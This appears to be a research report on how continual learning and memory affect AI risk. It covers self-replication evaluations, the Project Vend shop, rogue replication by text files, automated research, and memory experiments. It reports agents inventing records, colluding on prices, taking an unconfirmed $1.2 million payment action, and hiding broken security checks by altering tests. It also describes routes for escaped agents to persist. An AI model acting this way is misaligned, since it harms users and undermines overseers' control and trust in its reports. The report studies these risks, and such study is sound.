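The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting computers, but struggled to get past realistic protections on weights and to set up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks and other financial companies use, so they would probably have needed human help to use ordinary financial services. UK AISI expected these checks to become a weaker barrier soon because image generation had improved after the tests.

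Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute called the tasks simplified and said it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went far outside their task, but they did so to beat a test, not to set themselves up independently.

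According to UK AISI, a model that fails such tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine the steps in the real world. Testing the steps separately also leaves out the months an escaped AI would have to spend running a business, when durable memory and persistent knowledge would matter most.

### An AI shopkeeper

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the fridge. Claudius could keep notes on things like the shop's balance, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

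The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without researching them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop held the same drink for free.

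Claudius also repeated mistakes it had admitted. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Over a longer run, an agent can also record events that never happened. On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then began to act as if it were human. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Once it realised that it was April Fool's Day, it recorded an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke. The false entry happened to help Claudius return to normal, but an agent that relies on its notes could easily act on a more harmful one.

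Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

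One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time before it replied. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares these procedures to institutional memory. A checklist partly substitutes for persistent knowledge, because an agent that follows it can avoid a common mistake without understanding why people make it.

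Giving Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. An escaped AI that used its own copies as supervisors would have this problem too.

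### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs extended the idea of an AI-run office shop to other companies, and by August 2025 it had installed seven real machines run by AI agents, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Office shops are slow to run and hard to compare. Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business.

In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, each model runs the business for a simulated year. It manages stock and prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The main score is an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, adds that models start with $500 and can write notes and set reminders. A program trims their context to 69,000 tokens, but they write 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. That output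 would fill the context window roughly 900 to 1,400 times, so a model that kept no notes would lose access to most of what happened during the year.

By one estimate, a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. When that estimate came out in late 2025, models were getting better at running the business coherently for the whole year but still lacked the analytical skills for a top score.

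Newer models have competed with each other in the same simulated market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This is less than a fifth of the estimate for a good strategy, but the comparison is loose because the estimate was for a business without AI rivals. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which is very unlikely to have been a failure of memory.

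### Missing records, unused records and poor judgement

Missing records probably explain some of Claudius's early losses. It lost less money once it could see what each item had cost. But Anthropic changed the model and the tools in the same phase, so it is hard to tell how much the records contributed. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would help separate the two effects.

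It seems more likely that Claudius brought back the discount codes because it didn't use its record of the decision to end them, although it may never have written that decision down. An archive would help only in the second case. A human shopkeeper who had announced such a plan probably wouldn't forget it within days, even without a written record. The return of the codes is the experiment's clearest sign that Claudius lacked persistent knowledge.

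Many of the remaining failures in the second phase came from poor judgement. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected the actual chief executive.

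Perfect memory of the shop's past would probably not have prevented these mistakes, because the situations were new. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the model was trained to be helpful and so ran the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. A hostile AI would have less reason to be nice to its customers, so the shop's results may understate what an escaped AI could earn. Both phases also used models that are now several generations old.

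In another way, running the shop was easier than operating after an escape would be, because people did much of Claudius's learning for it. They noticed what went wrong, wrote new procedures, tightened its instructions and took back control when it appointed the wrong chief executive. When better instructions made discounts harder to get, the staff tried other tricks, and Claudius mostly fell for those too.

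An escaped AI would have to do this work itself. A frozen model can write a checklist in its notes as easily as a person can write one for it, which is roughly what people mean when they propose notes as a substitute for learning. It is harder to recognise that a loss came from a bad habit rather than bad luck, and to work out which check would have prevented it. Claudius did not reliably do this even when customers told it what was wrong. We don't yet know whether newer models can, and a good way to find out would be to test an agent that nobody is allowed to improve from outside.

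### Agents that spread as text files

Rogue replication usually starts with stolen or escaped weights, but some agents may be able to replicate without copying any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by AI safety writer Egg Syntax, describes this possibility for agents like those built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold. A few text files, about 50 KB in total, hold everything that distinguishes one such agent from another. Anyone can download the scaffold, and the agent uses a large model through a company's paid service. To replicate, the agent only needs to copy its text files to another computer and get the scaffold running there.

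Egg Syntax estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, which is 20 million times as much as the text files. Developers also guard the model much more closely than the files.

This works because the agent's durable memory is stored as text. If everything it has learned since release is in its files, then those files and access to the same model are enough to restore it. Continual learning in the weights, which is what people usually mean by the term, would make this kind of spread harder, because copying the files alone would not preserve what the agent had learned.

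*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) treats agents operating for months without their developer as an exception to its general preference for memory stored as text, which people can read and check. It still ranks opaque memory shared among many agents as a greater concern than agents that copy their own files.

An agent that doesn't have its own copy of a model depends on whoever supplies one. The supplier can cut it off, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Hosting and payment companies can also act against it. The agent might switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model, but a weaker model might be unable to keep it operating. Egg Syntax thinks shutting such an agent down could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, depending on where it runs and which model it uses. People would have to notice the agent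 first, which might take some time if it did no obvious harm.

Egg Syntax doesn't expect such agents to threaten civilisation, but compares them to computer viruses and thinks the most likely harms are scams, phishing and spam. Viruses can be hard to eliminate. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop a malicious program called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

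A population of these agents might also adapt even if no agent does so deliberately. Agents can edit their own files, so copies gradually diverge. Copies that are better at spreading and avoiding shutdown leave more descendants, so the text that made them better becomes more common. Natural selection could at least partly replace adaptation to opponents.

Selection would be a wasteful replacement for adaptation because it needs a large number of copies. It stops if defenders remove all of them before a resistant version appears, and it can't take the agents beyond the abilities of the models they rent. It also favours the versions that spread best, which may not pursue the first agent's goals. (Later experiments on memory examine changes in an agent's values.) Egg Syntax presents these thoughts as preliminary, and they explain how selection could replace adaptation without establishing how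 well it would work.

### The components in long independent operation

The table applies the removal test to an escaped AI with its own weights, the shops, and agents that copy only their text files.

| Component | Rogue replication | Project Vend and Vending-Bench | Personality self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Required for running a business over months, unless a human supporter keeps the records | Required, because the history does not fit in the context window | Required, since the text files define the agent |
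| Persistent knowledge | Helpful for earning money; stolen or donated money could replace it | Partly replaced by records and by procedures that people wrote | Partly replaced by the text files, if the agent uses them well |
| Skill acquisition | Replaced by training before release, if that covers every step | Partly replaced by newer models and tools | Replaced by access to a newer model |
| Adaptation to opponents | Required for surviving a long search; not used while the AI stays hidden | Mostly supplied by people, who changed the instructions | Perhaps partly replaced by selection among copies; untested |

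## Automated AI research and the learning of new skills

The second of METR's two main precursors of AI takeover is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. Many forecasts of explosive progress, including *AI 2027* and work by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), assume that AI systems will soon do this research themselves. An AI system doing research inside a company is much better placed to manage without learning on the job than an escaped agent on a rented server, because the company keeps its records, supplies its computers and trains its successors. Even if the system learns nothing as it works, its research can still lead to a successor that knows more.

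### Two ways to get a better researcher

Developer retraining can do all the learning:

1. A company gives its staff many copies of a frozen model.
2. The copies write code, run experiments and record the results.
3. People, or other copies, pick out what is useful, such as a more efficient training method, new practice tasks or transcripts of successful work.
4. The company uses this material to train the next model.
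5. The new model can do things the old one could not, and the company puts it to work in the same way.

Alternatively, the model can acquire skills during a project:

1. A model gets stuck because its existing skills are not enough.
2. It notices which attempts went better and changes itself accordingly, in its weights or elsewhere.
3. It can now do something it could not do at release, and it uses the new skill later in the same project.
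4. Other copies get the skill too, if the company can merge what different copies have learned.

A commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested treating a whole lineage of models, such as successive versions of Claude, as one learner. One version tries something, users complain, and the next version behaves differently. The lineage learns slowly, in one large step per release, and the developers are part of the learning process. This can look like continual learning, but under this report's definitions it is developer retraining. It still shows how much can improve while every model in use stays frozen.

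Retraining can also speed up later retraining, because each new model can help develop the next. In a hypothetical example, the first new model takes six months to develop and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. Four new models arrive in about 15 months, and the total never exceeds 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, however many follow. In practice, the speedup would reach a limit well before then, since a large training run takes weeks no matter who designed it. If each model instead took 110% as long as the last because the easy discoveries had run out, progress would slow from the start.

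This calculation doesn't include learning on the job. Such learning matters if it lowers the ratio, or if the ratio can't stay below one without it. The ratio could fail to stay below one because frozen models can't make the discoveries the next model needs, or because the developer can't turn the necessary lessons into training material. Byrnes's argument is mainly relevant to the discoveries, and Patel's to the training material.

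### Inventing a new field

Byrnes (2026) complains in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that people discuss continual learning as if the problem were losing track of information. He means something closer to AlphaZero, a game program that went from random moves to expert play by changing its weights over millions of games against itself. He points out that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

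Byrnes imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a data center for the equivalent of 100 years. Whoever opened it would find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks a group of frozen language models could not produce these, however long their context windows were.

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, a developer removes every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) from a model's training text, trains the model, then puts several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further or answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks.

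To produce each token, a language model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model with none of these concepts in its weights would have to build each one on the previous one in a single pass, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers for that. The next pass begins with the same weights, so the textbook is as unintelligible as before. A human student's brain changes as she studies the same book for weeks, so sentences that meant nothing to her in the first week make sense in the fourth.

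A commenter put the limit more formally, saying that in one pass a model with *D* layers can carry out at most on the order of *D* successive learning steps, no matter how much text is in its context. Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a small number of weight updates this way but doubts that they can imitate millions.

One commenter replied that a model isn't confined to one pass, because it can work something out in its later layers, write the result down, and read it in its early layers on the next pass. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answers that a good textbook already contains such explanations, and that a model's notes are just more textbook material. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach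 it.

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, so both sides were predicting its result. A smaller version, with a small model and a narrower subject, seems feasible, but a small model's failure would be weak evidence that a large one would fail.

A more important question for automated AI research may be whether the work needs a new field at all. The same commenter argued that it may not, because statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts and many easy discoveries remain. A model that combined known methods well could then produce its successor without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

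Byrnes gives this reply some unintended support. When another commenter objected that models already handle software tasks that take a person eight hours, he denied that they learn anything in the process. Someone who had read two billion lines of code, he said, could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew. If recombination is enough for a day of programming, it may be enough for much of AI research too. (He also lists conclusions readers should not draw from his essay, including that language models can't scale to superintelligence.)

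However, Byrnes also believes that a closed system of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights, which would limit retraining itself. If he is right, training each model on its predecessor's work would make models better at using old ideas until those ran out. A commenter disagreed, citing a system that had made progress in mathematics by using a program that checks proofs. Byrnes noted that people did mathematics for a long time without such programs, but left the question open.

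### Whether a poor learner can invent a good one

The most important discovery frozen models could make would be an efficient way to learn from experience, because it would give their successors an ability they lack themselves. Some people who expect rapid progress hope to train a superhuman AI researcher first and then have a million copies of it solve this problem.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls this "super implausible". He says that people have worked on the problem for the better part of a century, and that the automated researchers would lack the basic learning abilities of a child. He also thinks AI companies' behaviour shows that they don't expect to automate research soon, because if they did, they would not bother to teach their models to make PowerPoint slides.

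The second point is weak, since a company can expect to automate research and still want to sell slides in the meantime. The first is harder to judge. Inventors don't generally need the abilities they build into their machines; people who couldn't fly designed aircraft. But Patel could reply that research is itself a form of learning, so poor learners should be bad at it, whereas being unable to fly doesn't make an engineer bad at designing aircraft. His objection then depends on how far a model can get with the knowledge it had at release, which is also the main question in the dispute over Byrnes's argument.

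### Skills that come only from real practice

A model with every research skill might still be unable to win an election. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) asks why AI has been slower to master ordinary computer use than programming, even though success at both is easy to check (for example, by seeing whether a parcel is on its way). He thinks an underrated reason is that a skill also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point.

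A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to their own copy of a program, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company will detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour, at least until AI can build them. Models need this much practice because they learn so little from each training example. Patel estimates that they learn about one millionth as efficiently as humans.

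AI may learn to use computers by practicing on imitation websites, but it can't learn to run a political campaign this way, because nobody can build an imitation of, for example, Texas in 1948, when Lyndon Johnson won his Senate seat. A campaign also lasts months, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with one speech changed to see which speech mattered. Founding a company, trading in markets and winning court cases pose the same problems. Patel concludes that an AI would have to learn such skills as people do, from a small amount of messy real-world experience.

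He also sets out the opposing view, that inefficient training may not matter if the resulting model learns quickly within a session, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. People often say that new employees take six months to become productive, and perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window. One commenter estimates that someone who speaks a lot, such as a teacher, says about 10 million tokens a year, so six months would be around 5 million. That is probably too low for an agent that also reads documents and writes out its reasoning. Models in the vending machine simulation wrote 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year.

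It is an open question, as Patel says, whether enough training with RLVR, on tasks that a program can check, would produce a model this adaptable. His evidence that it would not is weak. It is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on long contexts if they were trained on short ones, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

AI research falls between programming and politics in how easily it can be learned through repeated trials. A researcher can repeat a small training run a thousand times with one setting changed and compare the scores, so this part of the job is about as easy to practice as any work. Choosing the direction for a run that uses most of a company's computers for months is more like choosing a campaign strategy, because the company will probably never find out what the alternative would have done. Retraining can therefore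 teach an AI to run small experiments much more easily than to choose the direction of large runs. A company can also keep people in charge of the rare large decisions and automate the rest.

An AI also may not need Johnson's skills to cause a catastrophe. An AI that steals its own weights or hacks a network doesn't have to win over voters. One that takes power slowly, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, would have more use for political talent. Patel's argument is strongest against scenarios in which an AI builds a company or a political following by itself, over years, against rivals who are good at it.

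### AIs that run their own fine-tuning

In his reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Greenblatt questioned whether developers' training methods are so different from human learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by finding out that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or by seeing it for themselves, and then adjusting. An AI could train on the same two kinds of feedback using reinforcement learning.

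Greenblatt thought an AI could probably learn the podcast work that Patel had found models bad at by running its own training loop. He thought companies hadn't offered this because it was a nuisance to build and other improvements were easier. The AI would be acquiring a skill with today's methods, without the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects. However, it would have to be able to tell good work from bad, and keep doing so while it trained on its own judgements. If it rewarded confident prose, for example, it would learn to write confidently whether or not the work was good.

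Greenblatt also expected companies to automate AI research fully before any AI learned on the job as efficiently as the best people. Companies could compensate for less efficient learning by building huge numbers of practice tasks, spending more computing power on each piece of feedback, and training a skill once for every copy to use.

He supported this by estimating what would happen in the reverse order. A human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, with the same amount of computation per experience, could fit over 3,000 lifetimes into one such run and would be vastly superhuman almost at once. (Having enough computing power but lacking one other part is an example of an overhang.) He added that learning this efficiently might need much more computation than a brain uses, which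 would make the jump smaller.

One reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was getting more efficient. Greenblatt answered that there wasn't great public evidence, and that he inferred the gains from companies' strong incentive to achieve them. Another reader thought that automating jobs such as AI research would require constant weight updates, because an AI that forgets has to relearn basic skills dozens of times. Greenblatt replied that companies could already make such updates but would gain little from them without more focused work.

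### Nesov's distinction

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two things that companies might sell as continual learning. In his view, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, gives it broad but shallow intelligence. Reinforcement learning, the other main stage of training, gives it deep, creative intelligence in a narrow skill. RLVR made reinforcement learning work for many different skills, but people still choose the skills one at a time before release.

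If continual learning only lets a model adapt shallowly to a particular job, Nesov expects it to be worth a lot of money and to displace workers, but not to make AI notably more likely to disempower or kill everyone. He makes an exception for AIs that add new skills by applying RLVR to themselves, because that would remove the step that depends on people. In this report's terms, shallow adaptation is mostly durable memory and persistent knowledge, while self-applied RLVR is a powerful form of skill acquisition.

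Nesov's claim covers only 2026–2028. He argued that shallow adaptation would not bring human-level general AI in those years if it wasn't coming then anyway. He thought a further increase in computing power around 2029–2031 would open up other possibilities.

Another participant in the discussion objected that continual learning could dramatically increase the length of the tasks an AI can complete. This seems to me the most serious objection, because the intrusions in 2025 and 2026 depended far more on records than on new skills. Better memory and a better understanding of the target might have let the same models get much further. Nesov could accept this, since a longer intrusion is still far from extinction, but it makes "shallow" a poor guide to how much harm an AI can do.

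Others thought the distinction would last a few years at most. One expected early continual learning to be limited and bad, so that the dangers would emerge slowly enough for people to react. Another agreed with Nesov about roughly the next five years but expected faster takeoffs in the 2030s. A third worried about the announcement of anything resembling continual learning and wanted public details of how it worked, so people could judge whether it would help automate RLVR.

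Nesov also hoped that job losses would alert the public to what was coming, but this drew more scepticism. One reader described a university professor who, in February 2024, offered students extra credit for correcting ChatGPT whenever it failed to name him as the leading expert in his field, because he believed the corrections were teaching the model. If people already think chatbots learn from their users, they may not be surprised when chatbots start to do so.

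### Agents that retrained their own model

Nesov's exception became less hypothetical in September 2026. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which one copy of an open-weight model powered a coding agent and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented database language. The application at first got none of its test questions right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training.

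The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They proposed it more often when they had training tools and the weights, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. They were less reliable at carrying out the whole update than at proposing it.

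This partly meets the exception. The agent decided by itself that its model lacked a skill and set out to train the model in it, the step that Nesov thought still depended on people. Because the agent learned of the problem through its work, a successful update counts as skill acquisition, not developer retraining, under the definitions used here.

In other respects it falls short. Irregular supplied the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the trained model, none of which an agent has when it uses a model through a company's paid service. The skill was a new notation for a familiar kind of task, which is closer to shallow adaptation than to creative ability. Fine-tuning can mean only copying examples, whereas RLVR has a model search for solutions nobody has shown it.

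The updates could also have effects the agent did not intend. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later, and that retraining could remove a learned refusal. Losing its refusals might help a hostile agent, but the same process could also damage a skill it needed or alter its goals, and the agent would have no easy way to check for either.

Other researchers have deliberately built systems that come closer to the exception. *SIA* presents a system that improves its own scaffold and weights without further human help once people have given it a task and a way to check the answers. In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to design training runs, but people still chose the type of task, the reward formula, the available models and the budget. Choosing what to practise in RLVR and how to score it may be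 harder to automate than the training itself.

There are early signs that models can alter their own weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its score on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That was the best of eight reported sessions, and in five of them the model ended up withdrawing its edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and two smaller versions of the model broke themselves. This is weak evidence, because the newspaper's automated newsroom wrote the article and found no independent replication of the preprint.

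A benchmark called PostTrainBench gives a better idea of how well agents can train models. As *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* explains, an agent gets a base model that has only been pretrained, a target test, one powerful graphics chip and ten hours, and can use any method. In one set of results, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across four small models and seven tests. The versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The developers presumably had far more than ten hours on one chip, and stronger agents have come out since, so the gap is weak evidence of how good agents will become.

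### How much research AI already does

The largest claims about automated research come from the companies doing it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company has a commercial interest in a high figure. The share could still have risen, even if the exact figure is unreliable.

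The share of research work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds research up. Suppose that people do research tasks one after another, and AI takes over 26% of the work and finishes it instantly. The work then takes 74% as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To reach the tenfold speed-up in METR's definition this way, AI would have to take over 90% of the work. The real effect could be larger, because AI can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller, because people have to check its results.

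OpenAI said in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to finish, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

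Spending data support the claim that researchers rely on these systems. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the cost of the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $150 a day in June to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The figures are again self-reported by OpenAI, and they measure researchers' use of the agents rather than their discoveries.

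If Willison is right about the cause, the jump fits the retraining route, because a new model arrived and researchers gave it more work. Anthropic also released several new models between February and August. Better tools and changing habits probably explain some of the growth at both companies, and all of it could have happened without the models learning skills during use.

Evidence from outside the companies is less favorable. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the project went wrong in similar ways, so the problems weren't unique to Claude.

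Two projects are a small sample, and people may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result is compatible with the companies' claims. An agent can lead many well-defined pieces of research and still be unable to produce a whole paper that an expert would accept, much as Claudius could order stock but not run a profitable shop. The agents' engineering was good enough to finish the projects, so they probably lacked something closer to research judgement.

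People acquire that judgement over years of practice, so it may be a skill that requires learning on the job. AI agents together gather research experience much faster than any person, but each frozen copy starts without it. The developer could train on the agents' transcripts, but it would need to know which research decisions were good, and that may take months to become clear. It would help to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test on a long series of projects, with expert feedback after each. If only agents that updated their weights improved over the series, that would suggest that agents need to update their weights as they work to acquire this skill. If agents with notes improved as much, or the next release outperformed them all, developers could probably manage without such updates.

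### The components in automated research

The removal test gives different results for different kinds of work, so the table separates them.

| Component | AI research within existing fields | Research that needs a new field | Politics or building a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Required for long projects, and easy for a company to supply | Required | Required |
| Persistent knowledge | Replaced by records and by training on past work | Required if Byrnes is right that the context window can't hold it | Helpful; a very long session might replace it |
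| Skill acquisition | Replaced by developer retraining, though perhaps not for research judgement | Required if Byrnes is right; untested | Required if Patel is right that RLVR won't generalise; many catastrophes would not use it |
| Adaptation to opponents | Not used, unless the AI has to hide from its developer | Not used, with the same exception | Required against capable rivals |

When a hostile AI does the research, retraining puts the new skills in its successor, and the developer has another chance to shape that successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing Agent-5 itself. A hostile model with less control might help build a very capable AI with different goals, and any danger would then come from the new model's goals. Skill acquisition would let the hostile model improve without being replaced, provided that the learning did not change its goals.

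## Experiments in which memory changes an agent's behaviour

An AI that can already move money or delete files could do harm just by becoming more willing to act or less careful, without learning any new ability. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a short note can shift a model's behaviour in this way even though its weights never change.

### A permission that spreads

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent carries the memory of a harmless task into an unrelated one. They tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

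In one experiment, a user asks an agent to do a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user replies with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finishes the chore and writes a note about the user for future sessions. Each model went through 120 of these sessions, covering 20 chores and six versions of the reply.

A new session then gives the agent a much more serious task. (A model that rated the stakes out of ten gave the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.) In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life, a user requests an action, and the details include a reason to check with the user first. The agent starts with no memory, with the full transcript of the chore, or with its own note. In all three conditions, its instructions tell it to be careful with risky or irreversible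 actions. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking.

The table shows how often this happened in the everyday-life scenarios, even though the chores had all been about coding.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
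| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

In one scenario, a change to a company's payment settings would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 questioned the change in all ten runs. When it had a memory note from a session in which it had deleted some test results, it applied the change in all ten.

In another 100 scenarios there was no user to ask, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. The notes made agents skip this check too, although a user who doesn't want interruptions has no reason to object to a check the agent runs by itself.

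Liang and colleagues distinguish mistakes in writing a memory from mistakes in using it. A writing mistake occurs when the memory covers situations that the original interaction did not, for example when permission to delete one file becomes a note that the user never wants to confirm anything. A mistake in use occurs when the agent applies the memory to a situation that the memory does not cover. A transcript records what happened, so it covers the same situations as the original interaction, and any unsafe action it causes must be a mistake in use.

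Both kinds of mistake occurred. A model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader. But narrower wording might not help much, because notes rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes.

### Kindness, criticism and broken tests

Memory also affected the agents' judgement of people's work. In some sessions, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from these sessions, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21% without memory. In other sessions, a user complained that uncritical feedback had caused them to fail. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

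A third experiment taught the agents to update failing tests. In ten consecutive sessions, they worked on a correct program that they could not edit. Its test was out of date, so updating it was the right repair. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard. The agents should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of runs when it had its own notes, 3% when it had no memory and 1% when it had transcripts.

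In one case, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Across the five Claude models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, and agents without memory hid it in none of 15. Most of the altered tests required the program to let unknown users delete things, so fixing the program later would have made those tests fail.

The transcripts probably did less harm here because they included the reason for each repair, whereas a typical note contained only an instruction to update the test whenever it conflicted with the program. Patel's coding assistant had a similar problem when its summaries left out the reason for an improvement.

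More capable models were not consistently safer. In one benchmark, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes raised the cheating rate on this benchmark from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8, but by only 4 percentage points for the older Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, rose from 18% to 19%. This may understate the notes' effect on Fable 5, because runs that reached the message limit counted as honest. Among the runs that finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%.

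These experiments show that the effect exists but not how common it is. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke it, simulated the serious actions and loaded one short memory at the start of each session, whereas a real agent would have to pick it out of many others. The results for broken safeguards also come from only six sets of notes per model at each stage. Opus 4.8 hid 41% of the faults after ten practice sessions but 18% after fifteen, a difference that may reflect the wording of particular notes more than the amount of practice.

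### Experience that teaches an agent to act

An agent's memory can make it less safe even if no user has told it to skip anything. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3, without changing the models' weights.

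The agents used two kinds of memory. One was a fixed collection of routines drawn from earlier tasks, including 812 tasks on imitation websites. The other grew as the agents reviewed their work after each task and saved the lessons. At each step, an agent retrieved the three most relevant entries.

The harmful tasks came from three benchmarks, with 100 browser tasks, 657 other web tasks and 269 instructions for a simulated household. With the fixed memory, agents carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On the browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the household tasks, it rose from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 657 web tasks, some increases were under two percentage points.

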